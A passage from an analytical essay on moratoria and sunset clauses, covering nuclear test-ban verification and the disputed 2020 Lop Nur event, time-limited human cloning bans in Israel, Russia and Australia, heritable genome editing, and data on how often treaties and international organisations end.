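| Yield of 100 to 1,000 tonnes | Improved implosion designs; trials of compact weapons | Likely above about 500 tonnes, unless a cavity muffles the explosion |

The treaty's drafters expected this problem and provided for on-site inspections. An international team could search the site of a suspicious event for radioactive gas and other evidence. But these inspections can begin only when the treaty enters into force, so the nine missing ratifications weaken monitoring as well as the treaty's legal force. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed an inspection in Namibia. Floyd told Kommersant that one group played the inspectors and others played the inspected government, and that the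 exercise used planted evidence but no nuclear material.

Governments also disagree about the boundary between an experiment and a test. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, write that the treaty never defines a nuclear explosion and that the exact boundary is hard to establish technically. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, a US advocacy group, maintains that all five recognised nuclear powers understand the treaty to ban any self-sustaining chain reaction. Both may be right, because governments can agree on a definition without being able to check whether a particular experiment meets it.

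### Substitutes for testing

The halt has also lasted because the nuclear powers found other ways to learn about their weapons, mainly computer simulation. The simulations depend on records of past tests and on new experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion.

In a subcritical experiment, scientists use ordinary explosives to compress a piece of plutonium, limiting the amount or arranging it so that no chain reaction can sustain itself. Instruments record how the metal behaves under extreme pressure, and scientists compare the results with their computer models' predictions to correct the models. The United States has run such experiments in tunnels in Nevada since 1997. The treaty allows them, as TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* notes. American laboratories also use powerful lasers to study the conditions inside an exploding weapon.

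These methods help the United States most. It has the results of 1,054 tests, and Rodgers and Bermudez judge its data and computer models to be the most advanced in the world. They give China's total as 64 tests, while Liang gives 45. Either way, China has less than a tenth as many tests to check its models against.

This imbalance gives the United States a reason to keep the halt, since its rivals have more to learn from new explosions. It also gives China more reason to cheat, particularly if it wants smaller warheads or new low-yield weapons. Simulation is good at showing whether an old design still works, but it is less reliable for an untested one. The substitutes therefore work best while governments only want to maintain the weapons they have.

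The nuclear powers were largely content with their position in the 1990s, which may explain the halt in testing as well as reciprocity, monitoring or substitutes do. The cold war had ended, and the United States and Russia were cutting their arsenals, so they lost little by giving up tests. Conditions are now less favourable, because China is expanding its arsenal and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

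### "On an equal basis"

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the defence department to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order's meaning was unclear. Lewis and Stein (2025), in the arms control podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy is responsible for nuclear weapons tests and already runs many kinds that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people took the order to mean a return to explosions, and others thought it referred to missiles. Statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the question.

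More than a year later, neither the United States nor any other country has announced an explosive test, and no report of a resumed test had appeared by early December 2026. Kimball's October 2026 review of the treaty's record, *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association), found no state openly violating it. It is harder to establish whether anyone has tested in secret.

### The disputed event of 22 June 2020

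In Geneva on 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, accused China of carrying out nuclear explosions, including one on 22 June 2020, and of preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tonnes (DiNanno 2026). He said China had used decoupling to hide the explosions. The United States had voiced suspicions about Chinese activities since 2019, but according to Liang this was its first direct accusation that China had broken its obligations as a signatory.

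Eleven days later another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, gave details. A seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from around Lop Nur, China's main test site, about 450 miles away (Brumfiel 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). Yeaw argued that it resembled neither an earthquake nor a mining blast. China called the accusation groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

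The 2020 event was very small. The ten documented explosions at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). Ground motion increases tenfold with each whole step in magnitude, so the smallest of those tests shook the ground about 140 times as strongly as the 2020 event.

Floyd's two public statements differed, which caused some confusion, but they are compatible because a network can register a tremor without finding evidence that a bomb caused it. On the day of the accusation, he said in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026) that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the alleged time. On 17 February, after Yeaw had named the exact minute, he said that it had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. They were far below 500 tonnes, and the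 data could not establish their cause.

Independent researchers have not resolved the matter either. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a signal with strong compressional waves at the time of the alleged test. Explosions tend to produce such waves, but so do some earthquakes, and NORSAR had good data from only one station. It said it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnels from March 2020 and from three days after the event. They saw no significant change, but a test could have taken place elsewhere on the site or left no visible trace.

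Accounts also differ on the type of rock, which would help show how well China could have muffled an explosion. Rodgers and Bermudez consider the site suited to decoupling because it lies in a salt lake. Liang notes that China's known tests took place in granite and other hard rock, where a cavity would be less effective.

The United States may have secret evidence that would settle the question, but it has not published any. The public evidence shows only that an explosion is possible. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, adds that the United States complained in a 2020 report that China had blocked the treaty organisation's access to data from its seismic sensors. Such blocking would justify some suspicion, but it is not evidence of a test.

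### The case for testing again

Supporters of new American tests argue that a halt is unfair if only one side observes it. Gondola's *Seismic Data Suggests Hidden Chinese Nuclear Test In 2020* quotes Yeaw as saying that the United States would not accept an "intolerable disadvantage". DiNanno said in Geneva that an era of "U.S. unilateral restraint" had ended (Fortune, 2026). Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, made a technical argument that does not depend on China. He wrote in 2024 that the United States should test new weapons in the real world instead of relying only on computer models.

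Most replies focus on what other countries would do. Experts quoted in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) expected them to resume testing too and use the opportunity to catch up. Rodgers and Bermudez agree that rivals would gain more than the United States, and also point to the expense of testing and its harm to people and the environment. Kimball also expects strong opposition from Congress and the public.

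The argument about catching up is convincing if China has not been testing. It is less straightforward if China has been testing in secret, because China would already be gaining some of the knowledge that the halt is supposed to deny it. But secret tests have to be small enough to hide, which is the main limit on what China could learn from them. If the United States resumed testing, China could test openly at full yield and learn much more.

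The size of the alleged disadvantage also depends on what China was doing. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest four possibilities: making warheads safer, improving their design, learning how to detect other countries' hidden tests, or an accident. Such an accident happened in December 1957, when an American safety test that was supposed to produce little or no nuclear yield exploded with the force of 500 tonnes of TNT. A programme to develop compact warheads would justify much more alarm than a failed safety experiment, but the public evidence does not distinguish between them.

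O'Brien's argument is strongest for designs that differ greatly from anything the United States has exploded. It is weaker for existing weapons, because American laboratories have maintained them without explosive tests for more than thirty years.

### Permitted small tests or visits to the sites

If the Trump administration insists on testing, Rodgers and Bermudez propose as a fallback that the nuclear powers could allow very small explosions, perhaps below 500 tonnes, under open monitoring. This would match the network's detection threshold and might end the arguments about tiny tremors, but it would legalise some tests that help to develop new weapons. The 1963 treaty likewise banned only what governments could verify, and they moved their tests underground, where testing was still allowed.

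They would prefer the nuclear powers to agree on a definition of a test and to visit one another's sites. The Arms Control Association and other groups recommended such measures in 2005, but some governments dismissed them as premature. In 2023 the head of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the country's warheads, offered to work on a system for countries to bring radiation detectors to each other's subcritical experiments.

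The same agency has also tried to improve detection from a distance. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel and recorded the effects with seismic, electromagnetic and other sensors. NNSA (2026) said the aim was to recognise decoupled explosions more reliably.

A week later, news organisations reported that the United States and China had been discussing visits to each other's nuclear facilities. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) described the Trump administration as pushing for the visits. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), citing a source who spoke to CNN, reported that China had raised the idea first. The discussions covered US national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. According to the Chinese news site Guancha, officials had also talked about test sites, but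 only informally, around meetings of the five permanent Security Council members. The two countries had not reached an agreement, and the United States planned to raise the subject again in the following months.

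## Moral objection, weak demand and written end dates: human reproductive cloning

Governments outlawed human reproductive cloning before anyone could do it, whereas the nuclear powers gave up something they had done for decades. Several legislatures wrote an end date or a review date into their cloning bans, so of the five cases, this one comes closest to an experiment on sunset clauses.

### Dolly, and two uses of one technique

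To clone an animal, scientists take an egg, remove its nucleus and put in the nucleus of a cell from the animal they want to copy. A chemical or electrical stimulus then starts the egg dividing as if a sperm had fertilised it. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place the resulting embryo in a womb to produce a child. In research cloning, often called therapeutic cloning, scientists keep the embryo in the laboratory for a few days and take stem cells from it, which can grow into many kinds of tissue. The early steps are identical, so a government that wants to allow research cloning but not reproductive cloning has to ban placing a cloned embryo in a womb.

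In February 1997 Ian Wilmut and his colleagues at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced in *Nature* that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. They had used 277 reconstructed eggs to get one lamb. In early March President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked private laboratories to hold off voluntarily. That November UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and science, adopted a declaration that described reproductive cloning as contrary to human dignity.

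### A patchwork of law

The only binding international ban is regional. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the European Union, opened a protocol for signature in January 1998. It prohibits any intervention "seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another human being". It has no end date, and no party may make exceptions to it. About two dozen states have ratified it. Britain and Germany have not, but both have their own bans, and Germany's dates from 1990, according to the Russian science site Vechnaya Molodost (2020).

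In 2001 France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty that would ban reproductive cloning, which almost every government opposed, and leave research cloning to each country. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted on banning both, because research cloning creates and destroys human embryos. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the talks, and a year later governments gave up on a treaty.

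In March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on governments to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". More countries opposed reproductive cloning than voted for the declaration, because Britain and several others that voted against it had outlawed reproductive cloning and objected only to the wording that threatened research. The nuclear powers got a partial test ban in 1963 by leaving out the underground tests they could not agree on, but the cloning negotiators refused to leave out research and got no treaty. In 2008 a working group of UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee was still listing options, one of which was to ban reproductive cloning and permit research for ten years.

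National bans are therefore the main restraint, but estimates of their number vary. According to the Israeli government's cloning bill of February 2024, more than 30 countries prohibit reproductive cloning and about 15 allow research cloning. Other tallies list about 70 bans. The totals probably differ because compilers count different things, since some countries have a criminal statute on cloning and others have only guidelines or a general rule about embryos.

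The United States has no federal statute against reproductive cloning. The House of Representatives passed bills in 2001 and 2003 to ban cloning for both reproduction and research, but the Senate never voted on them. Legislators were divided over research cloning in much the same way as countries at the UN. The Food and Drug Administration has claimed since 1998 that nobody may try to clone a person without its permission, which it would not give while safety is in doubt. Since 1996, Congress has also barred federal funding for creating embryos for research. Some states have their own bans.

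### What happened to the written dates

In June 1997 Clinton's National Bioethics Advisory Commission recommended a federal law against creating a child by cloning, with a sunset clause that would make Congress reconsider the ban after three to five years. Its members agreed that the technique was too dangerous to try on people but disagreed on the other moral questions, so they wanted the ban to last only as long as safety concerns justified it. Clinton sent Congress a bill with a five-year limit, but Congress did not pass it.

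California adopted a five-year moratorium on human reproductive cloning in 1997. Before it expired, an expert committee recommended a permanent ban, and the legislature enacted one in 2002 while allowing research cloning to continue. Israel, Russia and Australia also wrote dates into their cloning laws.

| Rule | Date in the text | What the legislature did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's moratorium, 1997 | Expiry after five years | Replaced it in 2002, before expiry | Became indefinite |
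| Israel's ban, 1999 | Expiry after five years | Renewed it in 2004, 2009, 2016, 2020 and 2024, at least twice after it had lapsed | Renewed and widened; still temporary |
| Russia's ban, 2002 | Expiry after five years | Let it lapse in 2007; restored it in 2010 with no fixed date | Lapsed, then became indefinite |
| Australia's ban on all human cloning, 2002 | Review after three years | Allowed research cloning from 2007 | Narrowed; the reproductive ban is indefinite |
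| Australia's limit on research with newer IVF embryos, 2002 | Expiry in April 2005 | Nothing | Lapsed |

Italy had a temporary ban too. According to the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, UNESCO listed only Israel, Italy and Russia as having one. Italy's began as a ministerial order in March 1997, and parliament made cloning a permanent offence in 2004.

#### Israel

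Israel's parliament, the Knesset, passed its law unanimously in December 1998, as BioWorld reported. The original text, reproduced in GLPHR's compilation of national laws, *Middle East*, set "a prescribed period of five years" for studying the moral, legal and scientific questions.

That study barely took place. According to Traubman's 2004 Haaretz feature, *The politics of cloning*, the expert committee that owed the health minister a yearly report produced a partial one in 2002 and a full one only in December 2003, weeks before the law expired. The Knesset's science committee started work on a renewal about a month before the deadline. Its chair, Mali Polishuk, wanted a permanent ban and approved one at the decisive meeting, where she was the only one of the committee's 13 members present.

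Her victory did not last. Hayadan (2004), an Israeli science news site, reported that the health and science ministers moved to restore the five-year limit. The draft also still contained the words "for a fixed period", so the committee had to meet again, and members who had missed the earlier sessions voted to reopen the question. Doctors and stem-cell researchers, some with patents in the field, argued that a permanent law would damage medicine. In March the Knesset passed another temporary ban by 37 votes to none, after about twelve weeks in which Israel had no law against cloning a person.

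The ban lapsed again in 2009. Meir Sheetrit, who chaired the science committee that year, told The Jerusalem Post that the government was "asleep on the job" and that anyone who had tried to clone a person during the gap would have escaped punishment. Members again decided against a permanent law, because scientists had persuaded them that it would deter researchers from starting even non-reproductive work. They extended the ban to May 2016, longer than the government had asked for. In 2016 the Knesset renewed it until 2020 by 31 votes to two, according to The Jerusalem Post.

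The law was due to expire on 23 May 2020. In a hearing recorded in the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 38 מישיבת ועדת המדע והטכנולוגיה* (2024), an official dated the next extension to July 2020, so there may have been a third gap. She said the expert committee now discusses renewal a year ahead to prevent gaps. The Knesset amended the law again in May 2024 and formally labelled it a temporary provision. The government had proposed a new expiry date of 31 May 2029.

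Each renewal also gave the Knesset a chance to fix gaps in the law. The 1999 law covered only the creation of a complete human being "absolutely identical" to another, which arguably left out clones like Dolly, because a cloned animal usually gets a small part of its DNA from the donated egg. It also did not mention splitting one embryo into twins. The amended version, the Knesset's *Prohibition of Genetic Intervention (Human Cloning and Genetic Manipulation of Reproductive Cells)* (1999), covers any embryo genetically identical to another person or embryo, and its stated purpose is to prevent reproductive cloning. In 2024 the Knesset extended the related ban on inherited genetic changes to cells other than eggs and sperm, because laboratories may one day be able to create a person without either.

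In its 2024 bill, the government praises this arrangement for forcing an active decision every few years, and predicts that a safe new method could appear within four or five years. But in 2004, a representative of the Israeli bar association told the science committee that the moratorium had only postponed the debate for five years. Both views have merit, because the deadlines led to better drafting but the Knesset has made the same decision about cloned children every time.

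#### Russia

Russia's temporary ban of 2002 expired on 23 June 2007. Two years later the health minister announced a five-year extension. RIA Novosti could not establish why the government had let the ban lapse or whether anyone had tried to clone a person in the meantime (*Russia extends human cloning ban*, 2009). The Moscow Times reported a deputy minister's warning that foreign scientists might come to Russia for experiments they could not do at home.

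The bill that President Medvedev signed in March 2010 replaced the five-year limit on Russia's human cloning ban with a condition that only parliament can meet. According to JURIST's *Russia president signs bill extending human cloning ban* (2010), it prohibits cloning people until the state has decided how to regulate the practice. The Antarctic mining ban similarly lasts until governments agree on rules for mining. Russia's ban was still in force in 2020 and still had "temporary" in its name.

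#### Australia

Australia's *Prohibition of Human Cloning Act 2002* banned every kind of human cloning and had a review clause but no expiry date. *Regulating stem cell research and human cloning in an Australian context* (2008) explains that a single independent committee had to review the act and a companion law on embryo research in 2005. The committee, chaired by the retired judge John Lockhart, read more than 1,000 submissions. *Lockhart review backs therapeutic cloning* (Beran, 2005) reports that the committee concluded Australia should allow research cloning.

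Parliament agreed a year later. The Parliament of Australia's *Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction* (2006) replaced the whole list of offences and changed the law's title. It allowed scientists to apply for a licence to create cloned embryos, but they may not grow them for more than 14 days. Anyone who puts a cloned embryo into a human or animal body faces up to 15 years in prison. The amendments also required a second review, which the Legislation Review Committee published as *Report of the Independent Review* (2011).

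The current text of the Parliament of Australia's *Prohibition of Human Cloning for Reproduction Act 2002* (2022) still requires a review, now every seven years, but since 2022 the review has covered only mitochondrial donation, a fertility technique described below. The ban on reproductive cloning began with a review date, but no one is now obliged to reconsider it, so it has become indefinite.

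The companion law also contained a true sunset clause. It limited research to surplus IVF embryos created before April 2002, and that limit expired on 5 April 2005. O'Neill (2005), in *Stem cell review committee meets in Sydney*, reported that researchers could then apply for licences to use newer embryos but none had yet done so. Australia's parliament had dealt with both rules in the same year and on similar subjects, but the embryo limit ended automatically, while the other rule could change only if someone acted.

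Apart from that embryo rule, every restraint in the table with an end date survived in some form. Where politicians still wanted the ban, an expiry date caused gaps in it but did not end it. However, opposition to cloned children was overwhelming in all these legislatures, so the results are a poor guide to what a sunset clause would do in a treaty whose members disagree.

### Risk, morality or lack of interest

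Cloning is still very dangerous, at least in the animals most like humans. When Traubman wrote in 2004, nobody had cloned even a monkey by Dolly's method. In 2018 Liu and colleagues reported in *Cell* that they had produced two healthy macaques from the cells of a fetus, after transferring 79 embryos to 21 surrogate mothers. Copying a living person would require adult cells, and of the 181 embryos the team made from those and transferred, two led to births and both infants soon died. In 2024 another Chinese team, Liao and colleagues, described a cloned rhesus monkey that had survived for more than two years, the only survivor from 11 embryos transferred. They had given its embryo a placenta derived from an ordinary embryo.

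No responsible doctor would offer patients a procedure with that record. Many supporters of the bans also object for reasons other than risk, so the bans may not weaken as the technique improves. Sheetrit said in 2009 that making new people by cloning would be wrong even if it became safe. Others object that a cloned child would grow up in the shadow of a person who has already lived, or that parents would be choosing a child's entire genome.

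Respected people in Israel have disagreed about human cloning. Michel Revel, a prize-winning biologist at the Weizmann Institute, argued that cloning might one day let an infertile couple have a genetic twin of the father or mother, and that this would not offend human dignity. Joseph Schenker, an IVF pioneer, wanted permission to split embryos for older patients who produce few eggs. But both opposed cloning adults while it was likely to cause miscarriages and birth defects. They joined the majority because of these risks, although the moral argument had not convinced them.

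Low demand is the least discussed explanation and perhaps the most underrated. Most infertile couples can use IVF, or donated eggs or sperm. Cloning would help only people who cannot produce eggs or sperm, insist on a genetic link to the child and accept that the child will be a genetic copy of one of them. There has been some interest at the fringes. A company linked to the Raëlian religious movement announced a cloned baby in 2002, and the fertility doctor Panos Zavos said in 2004 that he had implanted a cloned embryo, but neither produced evidence.

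The lapses in the law give a rough test of whether the bans are holding anyone back. Russia had no ban for 33 months and Israel had none for months at a time, yet no clinic is known to have used the opportunity. This suggests the law was not the main obstacle. The lapses cannot separate the effect of low demand from that of medical risk, because cloning was just as dangerous during them as before.

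Reliable cloning in monkeys would make it possible to test whether risk, weak demand or moral objection has prevented human reproductive cloning. If clinics in countries without a ban then offered it and patients came, risk would have been the obstacle. If nobody came, weak demand would be the better explanation. The laws would provide a separate test, probably first in Israel, where an expert committee has to report on the science and the Knesset has to vote for each renewal. A vote to keep the ban after the committee had called cloning safe would show that moral objection could sustain it alone. Opinion polls could help sooner if they asked people to assume that the procedure was safe. Gallup has asked Americans since 2001 whether cloning humans is morally acceptable, and only about a tenth say yes, but the question doesn't ask why.

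Many people also object to research cloning on moral grounds, but scientists, patients and investors wanted it. Traubman cites forecasts that stem-cell treatments would be worth more than $30 billion a year. California and Australia both gave way and allowed research cloning, but kept their bans on cloning children, which had no comparable lobby against them. Most likely, nobody clones people because it is risky and few want it, and legislators keep the bans because many people object to cloning on moral grounds and hardly anyone defends it.

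### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing is a harder test for a moratorium than cloning because more people want it. Scientists alter the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an embryo, so that the resulting child carries the change in every cell and can pass it on. Parents might use it to avoid an inherited disease, though most of them can already do that by creating several embryos through IVF and choosing one without the faulty gene. But editing might also lower a child's risk of common illnesses or change other traits, and that potential market is far larger than any for cloning.

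The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke this restraint within a few years of embryo editing becoming practical. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a third child followed. Chinese guidelines forbade this but carried no criminal penalty of their own. In 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and implanting edited embryos has been a specific crime in China since 2021.

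The comparison with cloning supports the importance of demand, but the two technologies also differ in difficulty. Editing an IVF embryo is much easier than cloning and far more likely to produce a living child, although it can damage DNA elsewhere in the genome or alter only some of the embryo's cells. He Jiankui succeeded with a small team, which nobody could expect to do with cloning at the success rates seen in macaques, however strong the demand.

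In March 2019 Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and 16 other scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing. One of them was Paul Berg, who had led the call to halt recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. They suggested that governments pledge to allow no heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that any country could go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted other countries for about two years and had broad support at home. The proposal was closer to a sunset clause than to a ban, since countries would by default be free to make their own decisions when the period ended. Governments never adopted it, but a five-year period starting that month would have ended in 2024.

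In May 2025 three organisations that represent researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable human genome editing. Most of their members develop treatments whose effects patients do not pass on to their children, so the organisations have a commercial as well as an ethical reason to distance their field from the creation of gene-edited babies.

Several companies are nonetheless working on embryo editing. Preventive, based in San Francisco, announced in autumn 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to research whether embryo editing can be made safe, and said it would not start a pregnancy unless the research supported it. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio have similar aims. Mainstream technology investors have never funded human cloning on this scale.

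The law remains mostly against heritable genome editing. In 2020 Baylis and colleagues examined the policies of 96 countries and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions. None expressly allowed it. Australia punishes intentional heritable changes with up to 15 years in prison. Israel's health minister may permit particular kinds of heritable change by regulation if they do not offend human dignity, an option the law does not offer for cloning. By July 2024 the expert committee had approved no study under that provision.

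The American restriction has the shortest term of all, one year. In December 2015 Congress forbade the Food and Drug Administration to consider any application to create a pregnancy from an embryo with heritable genetic changes. The rule is part of an annual spending law, so it expires each year unless Congress renews it, which Congress has kept doing. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out, and the full committee put it back within weeks. Yearly expiry has not made the rule fragile, because Congress has to pass the spending bill anyway. The companies now have a reason to lobby against the rule, which nobody has had with cloning bans.

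### A narrow exception: mitochondrial donation

Britain made one exception to its ban on inherited genetic changes, for mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe disease and early death. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg or embryo that has healthy mitochondria and has had its own nucleus removed. The child gets almost all of its DNA from the parents and a tiny share from the donor, and a daughter can pass that share on.

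Parliament changed its embryo law in 2008 so that ministers could later propose regulations for this purpose. After several scientific reviews and a public consultation, the House of Commons approved the regulations in February 2015 by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords by 280 to 48. The fertility regulator did not accept the technique for patients until December 2016, and it decides each case separately. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight children, born to seven women.

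Unlike cloning, this technique had identifiable patients with a serious disease, and some of them had no other way to have a healthy child genetically related to both parents. Supporters could also argue that it left the parents' nuclear DNA unaltered. Opponents warned that the exception would lead to wider editing. More than a decade after the vote, the exception has not widened, and Britain still prohibits reproductive cloning and the use of edited nuclear DNA in reproduction.

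Australia followed in 2022 with a law named after Maeve, a girl with mitochondrial disease. Licensed clinics may create embryos with genetic material from more than two people and place them in a womb, but no licence can allow them to place a cloned embryo. Parliament required an independent review of this new permission every seven years, and the first is due after October 2029.

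## How often treaties end, in larger samples

Most international agreements have an end date, as Israel's and Russia's cloning bans did, and nearly all the rest give governments some other way out. The five restraints described so far are famous partly because they lasted or collapsed dramatically, so they may give a false idea of how treaties usually end. Larger samples offer a check, although they cover treaties and organisations in general, few of which are moratoria.

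### Most agreements are written to end

The broadest evidence on treaty design comes from a random sample of 234 agreements that the political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew from the United Nations' collection of more than 50,000. The sampled agreements date from 1925 to 2004 and cover economics, the environment, human rights and security. More than half have an end date, according to *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019).

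At least two people read and coded each agreement independently. One team judged what problem the governments were trying to solve, and a different team recorded the agreement's clauses, according to *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009), an early account of the project. Koremenos's later book of the same title shows that just over half of environmental agreements have an end date, compared with more than 80% of economic ones.

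*Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos 2016), a chapter of that book, counts the other ways a state can leave a treaty or suspend its obligations. Withdrawal clauses appear in 70% of the sample. Escape clauses, which let a state suspend some of its obligations for a time without leaving the agreement, appear in 19%. Only 13 agreements, about 6%, have no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date. The ban on Antarctic mining, which states can leave only under certain conditions, is therefore much stricter than the typical treaty.

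Koremenos argues that governments set end dates because they can't predict who will gain from an agreement, and are more willing to try it for a few years than to commit for good. In the 1962 coffee agreement, exporting countries accepted quotas meant to raise and steady the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and wanted flexibility. A time limit let both sides sign, and by 1983 renegotiation had cut Brazil's share of the quota from 39.2% to 30.8%. Cooperation on coffee lasted for decades even though each agreement expired.

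Agreements that expire as planned complicate any attempt to measure how durable treaties are. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko compared American treaties with executive agreements, which a president can conclude without a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and found that treaties stayed longer on the official list of those in force. Koremenos objects that many of the executive agreements disappeared from the list because they had run for as long as the parties intended. Between 1957 and 1967, for example, the United States and Taiwan made four successive agreements on surplus farm goods, and a count of endings would record several failures even though the arrangement was continuous.

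End dates also seem to make agreements easier to reach. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found, in a random sample, that negotiations took twice as long when the agreement had no end date. Part of that difference may arise because governments choose permanent treaties for the subjects that are hardest to negotiate. But the result fits the coffee case, where an exporter had less reason to hold out for a better quota if it could renegotiate in a few years.

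### How often states leave

Withdrawal clauses are common, but governments seldom use them. Between 1945 and 2004, states ratified multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations 32,021 times and left them 1,547 times, about one exit for every 21 ratifications. Of 5,416 such treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 (3.5%) had lost at least one member by the end of 2004.

That percentage is low partly because many of the treaties were still young. Among the 265 treaties concluded in the first five years after the Second World War, 14% had lost at least one member. Some exits were merely administrative, as when a state joined a revised labour convention and automatically left the old one. But the count excludes threats to leave, which can win concessions without a formal exit. It would also exclude a retreat like Russia's revocation of its test-ban ratification, because that treaty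 isn't in force.

Exits tend to come in groups. India, Ecuador and Indonesia were responsible for 121 of the 176 unilateral terminations of bilateral investment treaties between 1995 and 2021. An average exit rate is therefore a poor guide to any particular treaty. Most treaties go decades without losing a member, while a few lose several at once when the same change affects all of those members.

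### Organisations that die, and organisations that only stop working

Intergovernmental organisations end much more often than treaties lose members. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) covers 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states and a permanent office. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) no longer existed. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, but a new organisation can expect to last longer, because that average leaves out the survivors. Of the 24 organisations founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015.

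| How the organisation ended | Number |
|---|---|
| A successor with a different mandate or membership replaced it | 61 |
| Its members dissolved it | 58 |
| It fell into disuse, usually for ten years or more | 48 |
| It merged with another organisation or became part of one | 40 |
| Its founding treaty expired | 4 |

Almost half of these organisations, 101 of the 218, were replaced, merged or absorbed, so much of their work may have continued. Scientists at Asilomar similarly ended a halt but kept many of the restrictions. Expiry is rare because governments seldom give an organisation an end date. One exception is the European Coal and Steel Community, whose fifty-year treaty expired in 2002.

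Death rates among international organisations rose sharply during the world wars, the Depression and the years after the cold war. *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020), a follow-up with slightly revised data, found that organisations with few members were more likely to die, and that security organisations were more than twice as likely to end as technical ones. The risk was greatest in an organisation's first thirty years and levelled off at around fifty years. *The Death of Major International Organizations* counts only 21 deaths of major organisations since 1815 and finds that they died at a considerably lower rate than minor ones.

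An organisation can also survive without achieving much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied international economic organisations from 1950 onwards and counted one as alive if it met at least once a year and made some progress towards its goals. About 52% were alive, around 10% were dead, and nearly 38% were "zombies", which kept their offices open and held some meetings but made little progress. The Arab Maghreb Union, founded in 1988 to integrate North African economies, did not hold a full meeting between 1994 and 2012. Gray attributes much of the difference to whether organisations can attract talented staff and let them make policy.

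The two death rates, 39% and 10%, are hard to compare because the samples cover different periods and kinds of organisation. Gray's result still matters for moratoria because it shows that survival on paper is weak evidence that members value an organisation's original purpose. The International Whaling Commission is a borderline case. For forty years it has failed to develop the whaling industry in an orderly way, the purpose stated in its convention, but most of its members no longer want it to. Gray's policy brief for the United Nations University adds change as a separate category, alongside life, stagnation and decline or death, and the Commission fits that category better than the zombie one.

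Organisations usually survive the loss of members, as the whaling commission did after Japan left. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organisation is more likely to end as the share of members leaving rises, but that organisations tend to survive when a region's dominant power leaves. Many of those powers later return, often after reforms. None of these samples measures how often governments lift a prohibition. The Commission could outlive the moratorium if members voted to resume whaling, and a ban can remain in force after the office that supervised it has closed.

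### What an end date does to bargaining

When a rule reaches its sunset date, its supporters have to find the votes to renew it, rather than its opponents having to find the votes to repeal it. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in 2007 that temporary laws therefore shift political effort from passage to later renewals. They are often easier to pass than permanent laws, because opponents give up less, but supporters have to keep working to maintain them.

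Studies of emergency powers have found that legislatures renew most temporary laws. The American tax credit for business research, introduced as a temporary measure in 1981, was extended so often that Congress made it permanent in 2015. Rebecca Kysar, who studies tax law, argues that lawmakers repeatedly extend such measures because each deadline gives them another chance to collect support from the businesses that want them renewed.

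Renewal is less certain when opponents control one step in the process. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a renewal of the ban to another bill, but that bill failed, and the House of Representatives never voted on renewal. The ban expired that September, even though its opponents had only 47 votes in the Senate, too few to repeal it.

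More often, opponents use the deadline to extract a change. The US government had used one section of the Patriot Act to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. That section lapsed on 1 June 2015, and Congress restored it the next day in a law that ended the bulk collection. It expired again in March 2020, after the two houses failed to agree on a further extension, and has not been restored.

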